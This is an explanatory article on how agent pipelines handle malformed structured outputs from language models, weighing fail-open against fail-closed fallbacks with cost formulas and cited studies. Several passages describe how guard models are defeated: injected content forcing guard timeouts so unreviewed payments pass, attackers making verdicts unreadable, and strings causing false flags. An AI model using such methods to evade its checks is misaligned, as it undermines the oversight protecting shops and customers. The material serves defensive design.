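# Fail-closed and fail-open handling of malformed model outputs in agent pipelines

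## What a structured decision is and what happens when it fails

An agent pipeline is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary code carries out the choice. Code cannot easily act on free text, so developers ask the model for its choice in a fixed format, such as a function name with its arguments, a label from a short list, or an "allow" or "deny". A structured decision is a model output in a fixed format that code acts on.

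Models sometimes produce malformed outputs, which are missing, unreadable to the program that receives them, or readable but in breach of the developer's rules. Every pipeline handles them somehow, even if nobody planned how. When a safety check's output is malformed, the pipeline fails open if it lets the checked action through and fails closed if it blocks the action.

### One refund, from prompt to action

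Take a shop that runs a customer-service agent. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for the money back. The application sends this message to the model along with a list of tools, which are functions in the shop's own software that the model may ask for. (Issuing refunds for a lost order is one of the example tools in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers.) If the model opts for a refund, its reply contains a tool call, which gives the tool's name and the arguments to run it with. Roughly:

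`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1182", "amount": 40, "reason": "lost"}}`

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The current internet standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), defines a JSON object as a pair of curly brackets around zero or more name/value pairs.

The application, not the model, moves any money. In the flow OpenAI describes, the application sends the model a request listing the tools it can call, receives a tool call, runs the code itself, sends back the result, and then receives either a final reply or more calls. Checks go between receiving the call and running the code.

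A validator, which is a piece of code, first checks the output against a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and values the output must have. The shop's schema might require `order_id` to be text, `amount` to be a number and `reason` to be one of three words. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard for the most common schema language, describes a schema as defining a set of documents, and a validator as a process that tests whether an input belongs to that set. The validator does not check whether the refund is a good idea.

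That question goes to a guard model, a second language model that checks whether content or an action is allowed. It receives the conversation, the shop's refund policy and the tool call, and it must return `{"verdict": "allow"}` or `{"verdict": "deny"}`. On "allow", the code runs `issue_refund` and the customer gets forty dollars.

This refund involves two structured decisions, a proposal (the working model's request) and a verdict (the guard's ruling). A language model wrote each one, and either can be malformed.

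### How an output can fail

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns developers that, without extra controls, Claude models can generate malformed JSON or invalid tool inputs that break applications. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* lists a related anti-pattern, which is to check only what users type and assume the model cannot produce malformed output. Malformed outputs are only one kind of failure in agents. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws 36 types of exception from 55 studies, including exceeded token limits, failed output validation, failed tool invocation, ambiguous goals and poisoned memory.

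A model sometimes returns an empty reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes replies of two or three tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that have no content but still carry the code for a normal ending. They typically appear after tool results, when the model treats its turn as complete. A reply can also contain text but no tool call. The Python sample in OpenAI's guide loops over the returned calls, so if there are none it does nothing and goes on to the next request, while the Go sample halts with an error. Refusals are also easy to miss, because Anthropic returns them as successful HTTP responses and an application that checks only for HTTP errors will not detect them.

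Developers cap the length of a model's reply, and a reply that reaches the cap is truncated, so a verdict can end at `{"verdict": "al`. This can happen even with structured outputs switched on, a setting that otherwise holds the model's text to a schema. AWS notes that a model that reaches the cap before finishing its reply still returns incomplete JSON.

The model may also write prose, as when the guard replies "This refund looks fine to me" where the code expects an object. A person would take that as an "allow", but a JSON parser, the routine that turns JSON text into data a program can use, will normally reject it. In a milder case, the model returns the right object but puts a sentence in front of it. Bray's standard requires parsers to accept all conforming JSON and permits them to accept other forms, so one parser may read an output that another rejects.

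Broken syntax is closer to a typing error, such as a missing bracket, a stray comma, or a `True` where JSON allows only `true`. The grammar does accept an object that uses the same name twice, such as `{"verdict": "deny", "verdict": "allow"}`, which the standard advises against but does not forbid. Bray calls the behavior of software that receives such an object unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last pair, which here is the "allow", while others report an error.

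An output can also parse but violate the schema because a field has the wrong type or an invalid value. For example, the amount might be `"forty"` where the schema requires a number, or the verdict might be `"approve"` where the schema permits only `"allow"` and `"deny"`.

Each field can be valid on its own while the combination breaks a cross-field rule. For example, if the proposal also includes the order total, it could pair a refund of 400 with an order total of 40. A guard that must list policy violations might return "allow" and list three violations. AWS gives the example of a date range whose start must come before its end, and it recommends further layers of checks beyond the schema for such rules and for business limits such as a maximum payment. Dusseault and colleagues bar a validator from accepting or rejecting on anything except the schema and the input, so the shop needs a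 separate lookup for facts outside the schema and input, such as whether order A-1182 exists or whether someone refunded it last week.

The last kind of failure passes validation. As JSON Schema's *object* page explains, listing a field in a schema does not make the field compulsory. Unless the developer also names it under the keyword `required`, an output may leave it out, and even the empty object `{}` is valid. A developer who described the `verdict` field with care but forgot that one line has a validator that accepts a ruling with no ruling in it. This is a silent failure: a wrong or empty output passes validation, so nothing raises an error. (OpenAI's strict mode closes this particular gap for tool calls, since it obliges developers to mark every field as required.)

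Whether the refund goes through then depends on a line of code that probably nobody thought much about. If the code blocks the refund only when the verdict equals "deny", an empty object lets it through. If the code instead requires the verdict to equal "allow", an empty object blocks the refund. The two versions behave identically as long as the guard returns well-formed verdicts.

### Failing open and failing closed

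Electric door locks present the same choice. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), from a door hardware website, describes two kinds. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it fails open in a power cut. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it fails closed. A fail-safe lock on an outside door lets anyone in whenever the power goes out, and locks that only control entry are much more commonly fail-secure. Most doors let people out freely with either kind. Where a lock does affect the way out, as an electromagnetic lock does, model building codes typically require it to release on a fire alarm or a power failure, because it could otherwise trap people in a fire.

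Locksmiths call a lock that opens on failure "fail safe" and one that stays shut "fail secure". In computer security, "fail-safe" has the opposite meaning, which is to deny access on failure. This usage dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Their rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so the system denies access by default and grants it only under conditions it identifies.

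They argue that a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends, when it has a bug, to refuse someone who should get in, which somebody soon notices. A mechanism that lists exclusions tends to fail by letting someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same difference applies to the two ways of reading the guard's empty object. Code that requires an "allow" holds up the refund, and an annoyed customer tells the shop. Code that only checks for a "deny" pays the refund, and customers rarely report a refund they received.

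Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, points out that the principle tacitly assumes the system's purpose is to use information. When such a system refuses someone, they keep what they had and get nothing more, which is safe. Refusal can be dangerous when software controls physical things. Massacci's main example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. The software denied the override, which was a normal state for it, but the people on board lost control of the plane and it dived. Refusing a refund is much closer to the information case, though the right default still depends on whether a wrong payment or a wrong delay does more harm.

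Ordinary software already offers this choice as a setting. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, lets operators attach admission webhooks, which are outside programs that the central server calls before it accepts a request to create or change something. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* documents a setting called `failurePolicy` for when a webhook is down, slow or broken. Under `Fail`, the default, an error in calling the webhook makes the server reject the request. Under `Ignore`, the server disregards the error and lets the request continue. Comments in the sample code label the two "fail-closed" and "fail-open". Operators also choose a time limit of between one and thirty seconds, and the server applies the same policy to a webhook that exceeds it.

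KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on that scales programs up and down with demand, overrides that default and registers its own webhooks with `Ignore`. It does this so that an unavailable checker doesn't stop people from creating or updating resources, according to *Admission Webhooks* in KEDA's version 2.13 documentation. Operators who need validation every time have to switch the setting to `Fail` themselves.

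Kubernetes also labels its count of rejected requests to distinguish webhooks that answered and refused from calls that ended in an error or a timeout. Without those labels, an operator would have trouble telling whether blocked requests came from a strict webhook or a broken one. The sample `Fail` configuration includes a "breakglass" condition that lets specially authorized users skip the webhook, so failing closed does not have to block everyone.

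### A malformed proposal and a malformed verdict

The same broken text has different consequences depending on which model wrote it.

Suppose the working model's proposal is malformed because the order number is missing. The code can't run it but can drop it, which leaves the shop's bank balance and order records unchanged. The agent has failed at its job for the moment, since the customer is still waiting, but no money has been lost.

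This holds only if the code drops the proposal. Code that fills in the gaps, for instance by refunding the full order total when the amount is missing, takes an action that no model proposed. And if the proposal was protective, such as freezing a stolen card, then doing nothing is the bad outcome. This is Massacci's objection applied to a different setting.

Now suppose the proposal is valid but the guard's verdict is malformed. Discarding the verdict still leaves the code to either run the refund or not, and holding it for later means not running it in the meantime. The malformed verdict may not show which answer the guard was giving. For example, a verdict that the length cap cut off at `{"verdict": "` could have been either one. Whoever wrote the fallback rule has in effect decided that refund, perhaps months earlier and without knowing anything about the order.

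Failing open and failing closed therefore apply primarily to verdicts. The Kubernetes setting covers the same situation, where a well-formed request is waiting and the checker has returned no usable answer.

### The possible responses

Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a lesson from a course on building applications with language models, teaches students to design fallback behavior in advance. It also separates a request that failed, a response from the provider in an unexpected shape, and content that does not meet the application's needs, on the grounds that each calls for different handling. When an output turns out to be malformed, the code can do one of the following, or several in sequence:

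- Repair the output, which means changing it by code so that it parses. A typical repair strips off the code fence, the row of marks that models often put around code samples, and keeps the object inside.
- Retry, by asking the model again, usually with the validator's error message attached and up to a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic recommends a higher length cap after a truncated tool call, a new user message after an empty reply that persists, and usually a different model after a refusal.
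- Block the action. The refund does not run.
- Ask a person. A member of the shop's staff looks at the refund and rules on it in the guard's place.
- Use a default, a preset value that stands in for the missing one. For a verdict, a preset "deny" has the same effect as blocking and a preset "allow" the same effect as proceeding.
- Proceed, and run the refund as though the guard had allowed it.

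## Choosing between blocking and proceeding

If repairs and retries fail, the code has to block the refund, ask a person, or let it through. The best choice depends on how likely the refund is to be harmful, and on how bad it would be to block a harmless refund or let a harmful one through.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given that the guard's verdict on it was unreadable. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful action through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Assume for simplicity that right decisions cost nothing. Proceeding is a mistake only when the action is harmful, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking is a mistake only when the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

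p > B / (B + H)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. It can therefore make sense to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose a wrongly blocked action costs $5 in staff time and annoyance, and a harmful action that goes through, such as a payment to a fraudster, costs $50,000. The threshold is 5/50,005, or about 0.01%, so blocking is better even if only one in 5,000 payments with unreadable verdicts is harmful. For the forty-dollar refund, the threshold is 5/45, or about 11%. For an action that is cheap to reverse, such as tagging a support ticket, a mistake might cost $2 to undo. That raises the threshold to 5/7, or about 71%, so the code should normally add the tag.

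Only the ratio of H to B matters, but both must be measured from the same baseline. If staff will pay a blocked refund the next day anyway, B is the cost of a day's delay and some staff time, not forty dollars. Elkan found this kind of mistake in the cost table of a well-known German credit dataset. The table assigns the bank a cost for rejecting a good customer but none for rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way.

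The costs can also change from one action to the next. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, concludes that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes rise. A single fail-open or fail-closed switch for a whole pipeline has this problem, since it treats the ticket tag and the $50,000 payment alike.

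Some designers have in effect already weighed the harm of wrongly blocking against the harm of wrongly proceeding. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that stops confidential data from leaving a company through prompts to coding agents. It blocks on a timeout, an API error, invalid JSON or an unrecognized verdict, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible while a false alarm merely inconveniences a developer. In other settings, such as organ transplantation, both mistakes do serious harm. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to the choice between keeping a donor kidney in the normal allocation sequence and routing it out of sequence. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the kidney stays in sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

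### Asking a person

Let R be the loss from conducting a review, and let m be the fraction of harmful actions that the reviewer misses. If we ignore harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, asking for a review has an expected loss of R + mpH. This is lower than the expected loss from proceeding when p > R / ((1 − m)H), and lower than the expected loss from blocking when p < (B − R) / (B + mH).

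Here are the expected costs for the forty-dollar refund, if a wrongful block costs $5, a review costs $2 and the reviewer misses one harmful refund in ten:

| Chance that the refund is harmful | Proceed | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.40 | $2.04 | $4.95 |
| 15% | $6.00 | $2.60 | $4.25 |
| 50% | $20.00 | $4.00 | $2.50 |

Asking is cheapest between about 6% and 33%. For the $50,000 payment, with the other figures unchanged, it is cheapest only between about 0.004% and 0.06%. Above that range, blocking is cheapest, because each harmful payment sent to this reviewer still carries an expected loss of $5,000. The most dangerous actions are therefore not always the ones to send to a person. If a wrongful block costs $500 instead of $5, asking remains cheapest up to about 9%.

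These three zones are a version of Chow's rule (1970). If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining to answer, a classifier should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and otherwise decline. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability is often unnecessary. When c is 0.2, for example, the answer is yes at both 88% and 96%. The shop only needs to know which zone a refund falls in.

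R can mostly be calculated from routine records. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. The reviewer's reliability is harder to measure, and it can fall as people tire of approving requests. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes reliability in its rule for when a junior agent should hand work to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should escalate when its confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of getting it right, γ is the penalty for asking and L is the loss from an error. This threshold is lower when the senior is less reliable.

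Models' own thresholds for escalating to a reviewer vary widely, which is a good reason to put the rule in code, where people can read it, rather than let the working model decide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. If the reviewer is always right, a model should escalate when its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of labor cost to error cost. When an error costs four times as much as a review, that threshold is 75%. With no costs stated, the models' implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%, and neither size nor model family predicted them. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%, and fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked examples raised its share to almost 100%. None of these is a current frontier model.

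Asking for confirmation can also cause longer delays when many systems ask at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat dead lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride and videos of them standing in the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively. A shop whose guard breaks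 on a busy day would face a similar backlog of refund requests, though the delays would not block traffic.

### How small failure rates add up

An agent may call its guard before every action. Suppose a task involves 200 checks, each with an independent 0.5% chance of returning an unreadable verdict. About 63% of tasks (1 − 0.995^200) would then hit at least one unreadable verdict. A pipeline that ends the task at that point would stop all of these tasks, while one that fails open would let each of them take at least one unchecked action.

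If the result of one retry is independent of the first attempt, both attempts fail only 0.0025% of the time (0.005 squared), and the share of affected tasks drops to about 0.5%. However, whatever broke the first attempt may well break the second. If half of the failures recur on the retry, about 39% of tasks are still affected.

A fail-closed policy blocks every request when the guard itself is down, so the product's availability is the main model's availability multiplied by the guard's, according to tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*. If the model is up 99.9% of the time and the guard 99.5%, the product is up 99.4% of the time, and the guard accounts for most of the downtime. The post describes a typical outage in which the main model was healthy all night but every request failed for forty minutes. The safety classifier had timed out, and an exception handler that nobody had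 thought of as a policy turned the timeout into a refusal.

Withholding can also greatly reduce the number of correct answers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested SilentGuard, a layer that withholds a tool's result when it fails a consistency check. When tools returned wrong data without an error, unguarded agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs, averaged over seven open models. SilentGuard produced fewer wrong answers than no guard, blind retries or any published method in the comparison, but mostly by answering that the count could not be determined. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. This trade-off is still reasonable where a wrong count does damage, since unguarded agents gave more than four wrong answers for every right one. It would be a poor trade-off if the tool were rarely faulty and the check often rejected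 good data.

### Why ordinary traffic gives the wrong probability

In this rule, p is the share of fraud among payments whose verdicts were unreadable. The logs show the share of fraud in ordinary traffic, which equals p only if fraudulent and harmless payments produce unreadable verdicts equally often. If one payment in 100,000 is fraudulent, using that share as p gives 0.001%, a tenth of the threshold for the $50,000 payment, so the code would proceed even if the true p were above the threshold.

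Suppose instead that an attacker can make the verdict unreadable on half of the fraudulent payments, while verdicts on harmless payments are still unreadable 0.5% of the time. If 100 out of 10 million payments are fraudulent, the unreadable verdicts cover 50 fraudulent payments and about 50,000 harmless ones. So p is about 0.1%, ten times the threshold, and the code should block. The total number of unreadable verdicts has risen by only about 0.1%, too little to notice on a dashboard. An attacker who sees the trick work will presumably send more fraudulent payments.

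Elkan's formula corrects a probability when the base rate changes, but it assumes that cases within each class look the same as before. An attacker who learns to break the guard changes what the harmful cases look like. The assumption can also fail without an attacker, because a long and tangled case is more likely to run the guard past its length cap and may also be more likely to be one the guard should refuse. A plain outage affects harmful and harmless actions alike, so the ordinary rate is then a fair estimate, at least until somebody causes an outage on purpose or exploits one.

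Web browsers face a similar choice when they ask an outside server whether a site's security certificate has been revoked. If the server doesn't answer, browsers have generally accepted the certificate, which is called soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains that this rarely stops attackers, because anyone using a revoked certificate must already be intercepting the victim's traffic and can usually block the check too. An earlier post on the blog (ImperialViolet, 2012) compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A soft-fail check may work 99% of the time and still be worthless, because it fails when there is an attack.

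Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that outside content read by a language-model agent can keep its guard from returning a verdict in time. They ran ten shopping tasks under attack with a thirty-second limit on the guard. When a timeout meant "allow", the agent submitted a payment that no guard had reviewed. It also completed six of the ten tasks, compared with five without an attack, so a team that tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. When a timeout meant "block", the guard stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks.

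Blocking can thus be the attacker's goal. tianpan.co cites research in which strings of about thirty characters made Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flag over 97% of the requests that contained them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either policy. That is true in a sense, but the losses differ. A shop that fails closed loses sales until it finds the offending content, while one that fails open may lose money to someone it cannot trace.

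If p is this unreliable, it makes sense to rely on the other quantities. Qian advises against basing a design on the frequency of rare disasters, which is "exactly what history gets wrong", and suggests reducing the detector's miss rate and capping the size of the loss. If the shop limited refunds paid without a readable verdict to $200 a day, it could lose at most $200 a day on them, whatever p turns out to be.

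Qian also proves that a detector that cannot distinguish a group of safe tasks from a group of fatal ones lets both through at the same rate. This applies to code whose only information is that the verdict was unreadable, so no fallback rule based on that alone can separate good refunds from bad ones. But the code can still read the proposal. It can check the amount, the recipient and the tool, and pay a $10 refund while holding a $1,000 one.

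### A safe state for each action

Blocking is not always safe, as Massacci's plane crash example showed. Some structured decisions exist to prevent harm, and others are made partway through a task.

| Structured decision | If the code drops it | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | The customer waits | Hold it for staff |
| Raise a smoke or intrusion alarm | Nobody comes | Sound the alarm |
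| Mark a patient's message as urgent | The message joins the routine queue | Treat it as urgent until a nurse has read it |
| Credit account B after debiting account A | The money is in neither account | Complete the credit or reverse the debit |

The cost rule covers these cases if the labels are right. For an alarm, the "harmful action" is a false alarm and the "wrongful block" is a missed emergency. Suppose a false alarm costs $50 of a nurse's time and society puts the cost of a missed emergency at $1 million. Suppressing the alarm is then the better choice only if the chance that it is false exceeds 1,000,000/1,000,050, or about 99.995%. In practice the code should raise the alarm every time it cannot read the output. (If that produces hundreds of false alarms a day, nurses will start to ignore them, and the $50 figure is far too low.)

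Transactions need a different remedy because the safe response depends on which steps are already complete. Blocking is fine before the shop debits the customer. After the debit, the shop has to finish the transaction or reverse it, and reversing it must not require another check by the guard that just failed. A careful developer would therefore run the check once, before the first step, and have it cover the whole transaction.

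A system can fail closed by default and still make exceptions for emergencies. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate between a language model and a robot's motors that fails closed for ordinary mission actions. It rejects an action if a field is missing, the mission has expired or the policy checker has an error. But a robot that freezes while pressing on an object or a person is not safe, so the paper suggests authorizing a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. These have a separate policy with narrow conditions. The design does not allow the robot to execute the model's raw action because the authorization program has crashed.

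Whoever writes the fallback therefore has to say, for each action, what condition the world should be in when no verdict arrives.

### The case for failing open

Several large vendors let requests or actions proceed when a check breaks. Microsoft documents that if the content filter on its hosted models is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error marker. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes the defaults of DefenseClaw, a tool that inspects coding agents' actions before they run. If its central service is unreachable, or returns an error code, malformed JSON or a reply that specifies no action, DefenseClaw allows the agent's action, prints a warning and writes to a log. Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool because a background program is restarting is worse than a short gap in monitoring. It recommends failing open on laptops,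 build machines and best-effort production systems. It recommends blocking on both unreachable services and bad responses only for regulated systems with many customers.

The argument for proceeding is that checks break far more often than attacks occur. ImperialViolet explains why browsers soft-fail when a certificate revocation check gets no answer: networks are unreliable, hotel login pages block the lookup, and a check that can stop everything is an attractive target. If every browser required an answer, disabling one revocation service would take down many websites.

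On November 18, 2025, software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, could not read an updated file for its bot-detection model, and the company's network suffered significant failures for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the software should have fallen back on checked defaults and let traffic pass. In this case H is small, because letting some bots through is a nuisance, and B is enormous, because stopping everybody's traffic defeats the purpose of the network.

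There is some evidence that most fail-open code in agents does little harm. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. It found 146 gaps where the code should have rejected an invalid reply but instead used a default or passed the failure on as a normal result. Only 23 of these were technically exploitable, and the missing check would have hindered the attack in only one of those. Blocking at all 146 would therefore have prevented few attacks, though the count covers only security exploits, not ordinary mistakes.

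Another argument is that people get rid of guards that annoy them. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026), an engineer's account of a broken code scanner, otherwise argues for failing closed, but it treats the false-alarm rate as a security property because people are tempted to bypass a guard that keeps stopping legitimate work. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), on checking agents' commands before they run, likewise calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless". It sets a minimum level of safety and then lets through as much correct work as possible, which is a practical substitute for the cost rule when nobody can estimate H. The paper assumes that the agent is buggy, not malicious.

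These arguments are good where harm is small, reversible and unrelated to the failure. They are much weaker when somebody can cause the failure, which is why ImperialViolet itself calls soft-fail "completely useless" in browsers. It makes an exception for signed programs that arrive by email, because having to intercept the victim's traffic is a real obstacle for an attacker who would otherwise only need to send a message. A fail-open guard is also worth having if breaking it takes more effort than the attack would otherwise need. Guards on agents that read web pages often fail this test, because the page that carries the attack can also disable the guard.

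The second weakness of failing open is that it relies on somebody reading the warning. A missing Python package left the scanner with an empty list of patterns to search for. It reported that it could not run, found nothing and let the commit through, and nobody saw the message at the time. Microsoft's error marker helps only if the application checks for it. Passing the warning to the agent isn't enough either. In the SilentGuard experiments, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. Cisco's page recommends failing open by default, but it also gives a reason to fail closed. It says that a nonsensical reply is probably a misconfiguration that operators should be clearly alerted to, and that failing closed makes it impossible to ignore.

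A fail-open check can also prevent stricter checks after it from working. Weng and colleagues describe an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, in which a model must answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". Five of the six return paths allow the action, including those for an empty reply, an unparseable reply and a failed request. Two later guards would block the action if the check raised an error, but the check converts errors into "allow", so none reach them.

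A third option is often better than failing open or failing closed. Cloudflare now falls back first on the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". It chooses between open and closed for each case only if that configuration is unavailable. This suits a policy file better than a verdict, since yesterday's ruling on one refund doesn't help decide another today. For verdicts, tianpan.co suggests a simpler check, such as a pattern match or a smaller local model, and an alert each time the code bypasses the main guard. When its main guard fails, the shop could follow a plain rule, paying refunds under $50 to customers who have had none in the past three months and holding the rest for staff.

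## Parsing, repairing and retrying a malformed output

When a model's output is malformed, most pipelines first try to repair the text or ask the model again, and they choose between blocking and proceeding only if that fails. How often they reach that final fallback depends on how well the recovery steps work. The recovery steps can also let an action through by themselves, because code that tolerates errors has to guess what the model meant.

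### The usual sequence

Suppose the shop's agent replies "Here is the refund:" and then, inside a code fence, gives the arguments `{"order_id": "A-1182", "amount": "40", "reason": "late"}`. A typical pipeline handles the reply like this:

1. It finds the JSON and removes the sentence and the fence around it.
2. It parses what remains into data.
3. It checks that the required fields are present and have the right types. The amount here is text, so the code either rejects it or converts it to the number 40.
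4. It checks permitted values and cross-field rules. The shop accepts only three reasons, and "late" is not one of them.
5. It sends the rejected output back to the model with the error message and asks for a corrected version.
6. If the output still fails after a set number of retries, it gives up and returns an error.

A failure at one stage usually prevents the later checks from running. If the pipeline skips the first step, the parser stops at the code fence and reports a JSON syntax error. The model must then use a retry to remove the fence before it gets an error message about "late".

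### What fails in practice

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Amit Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, covering 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Its pipeline answered questions in three steps. It identified people, places and other entities in the question, listed facts about them, and wrote an answer with a confidence score. The prompt for each step included that step's schema and an instruction to return only JSON. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a schema, validated each reply without any repair beforehand. When a reply failed, the pipeline sent it back to the model with the error message, up to three times per step.

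In total, 1,126 attempts failed:

| Problem | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the object | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length outside the limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the object | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Empty reply | 1 | 0.1% |

Each failure has one label, and code fences take priority over other faults, so a reply that was both fenced and too long counts as fenced. Missing brackets and stray commas were very rare. All 681 fenced objects contained readable JSON inside the fences.

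Failure rates ranged from 3.5% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall rate of 28.2% mostly reflects Haiku, which produced 878 of the failures, and falls to 9.3% without it. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each failed on about 14% to 16% of attempts, but for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote badly formed identifiers, Sonnet 4.6 wrote text that was too long, and GPT-4o returned the schema itself.

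Most of these runs recovered after retries, and 948 of 973 completed all three steps. Haiku 4.5 accounts for 24 of the 25 that didn't. All 475 of its first attempts had a fence, which the prompt explicitly forbade. It took 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with three if every reply had passed.

Removing the fences would have solved only part of the problem. When Amit Verma stripped them afterwards and validated the contents, 48.0% of the objects passed. Of the 354 that failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 had a malformed identifier and one lacked a field. None of these faults appeared in the original error messages because the parser had stopped at the fence. The pass rate was 90% for Claude Sonnet 5 but 45% for Haiku, so a team that counts each removed fence as a successful repair could greatly overestimate its success with some models.

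Some failures arguably happened because the schema was too strict. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Amit Verma raised the length limits and revalidated the same stored replies, all 18 of the model's length failures passed and its failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`, which failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter. If nothing later in the pipeline depends on such a restriction, relaxing it is cheaper than paying for retries.

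The study has a single author, who wrote the schemas, designed the categories and checked the labels. A different schema would produce a different mix of failures, and newer models have overtaken all nine. The study also measures only format. A completed run may contain a wrong answer in valid JSON, so the 97% completion rate is an upper limit on how often the pipeline produced a correct answer.

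### Why retries are not independent

One retry cuts a 0.5% failure rate to 0.0025% only if the attempts fail independently, and Haiku 4.5's attempts did not. The totals in Amit Verma's study give the following rates:

| Attempt at a step | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Second | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Third | 235 | 144 | 61% |
| Fourth | 144 | 24 | 17% |

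The first error message was always about syntax. On the second attempt, 165 replies still had a fence and so led to another message about syntax. No later reply had one, and every failure from the third attempt on was a length violation. By the fourth attempt, each remaining step had received at least one message about length, and 120 of 144 passed. That suggests the model could usually fix the problem once the message named it. (The study never retried without an error message, so some of these replies might have passed anyway.)

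In all 24 steps that ran out of retries, the same field exceeded its length limit on all four attempts, though the code fence hid this on the first. In 23 of them, the pipeline used two of its three retries to report syntax errors, which left one attempt after the first message about length. Removing the fence before composing the message would have avoided this and changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, but Amit Verma didn't test whether it would reduce failures.

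A retry also has a longer prompt than the first attempt, and a cluttered prompt can make a small model abandon the format. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, had models give advice in the voice of a fictional character and also return their assessment as a JSON object. In one task, an exhausted user planned to have three energy drinks before a pitch to investors. These are the numbers of runs, out of 20, in which the models returned no usable structure:

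| Prompt | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Short and clean | 0 | 1 |
| With 8–10 turns of misleading, in-character chat | 5 | 17 |
| With a long, anxious message from the user as well | 16 | 20 |
| With sample replies in the character's voice as well | 19 | 20 |

The models typically wrote in-character prose instead of the structured output, but the prose still contained some of the right advice. Llama's average score on everything it wrote fell from 0.78 to 0.38, while its score on the structured fields fell to the minimum. A parser that reports only "no JSON found" would not show this difference.

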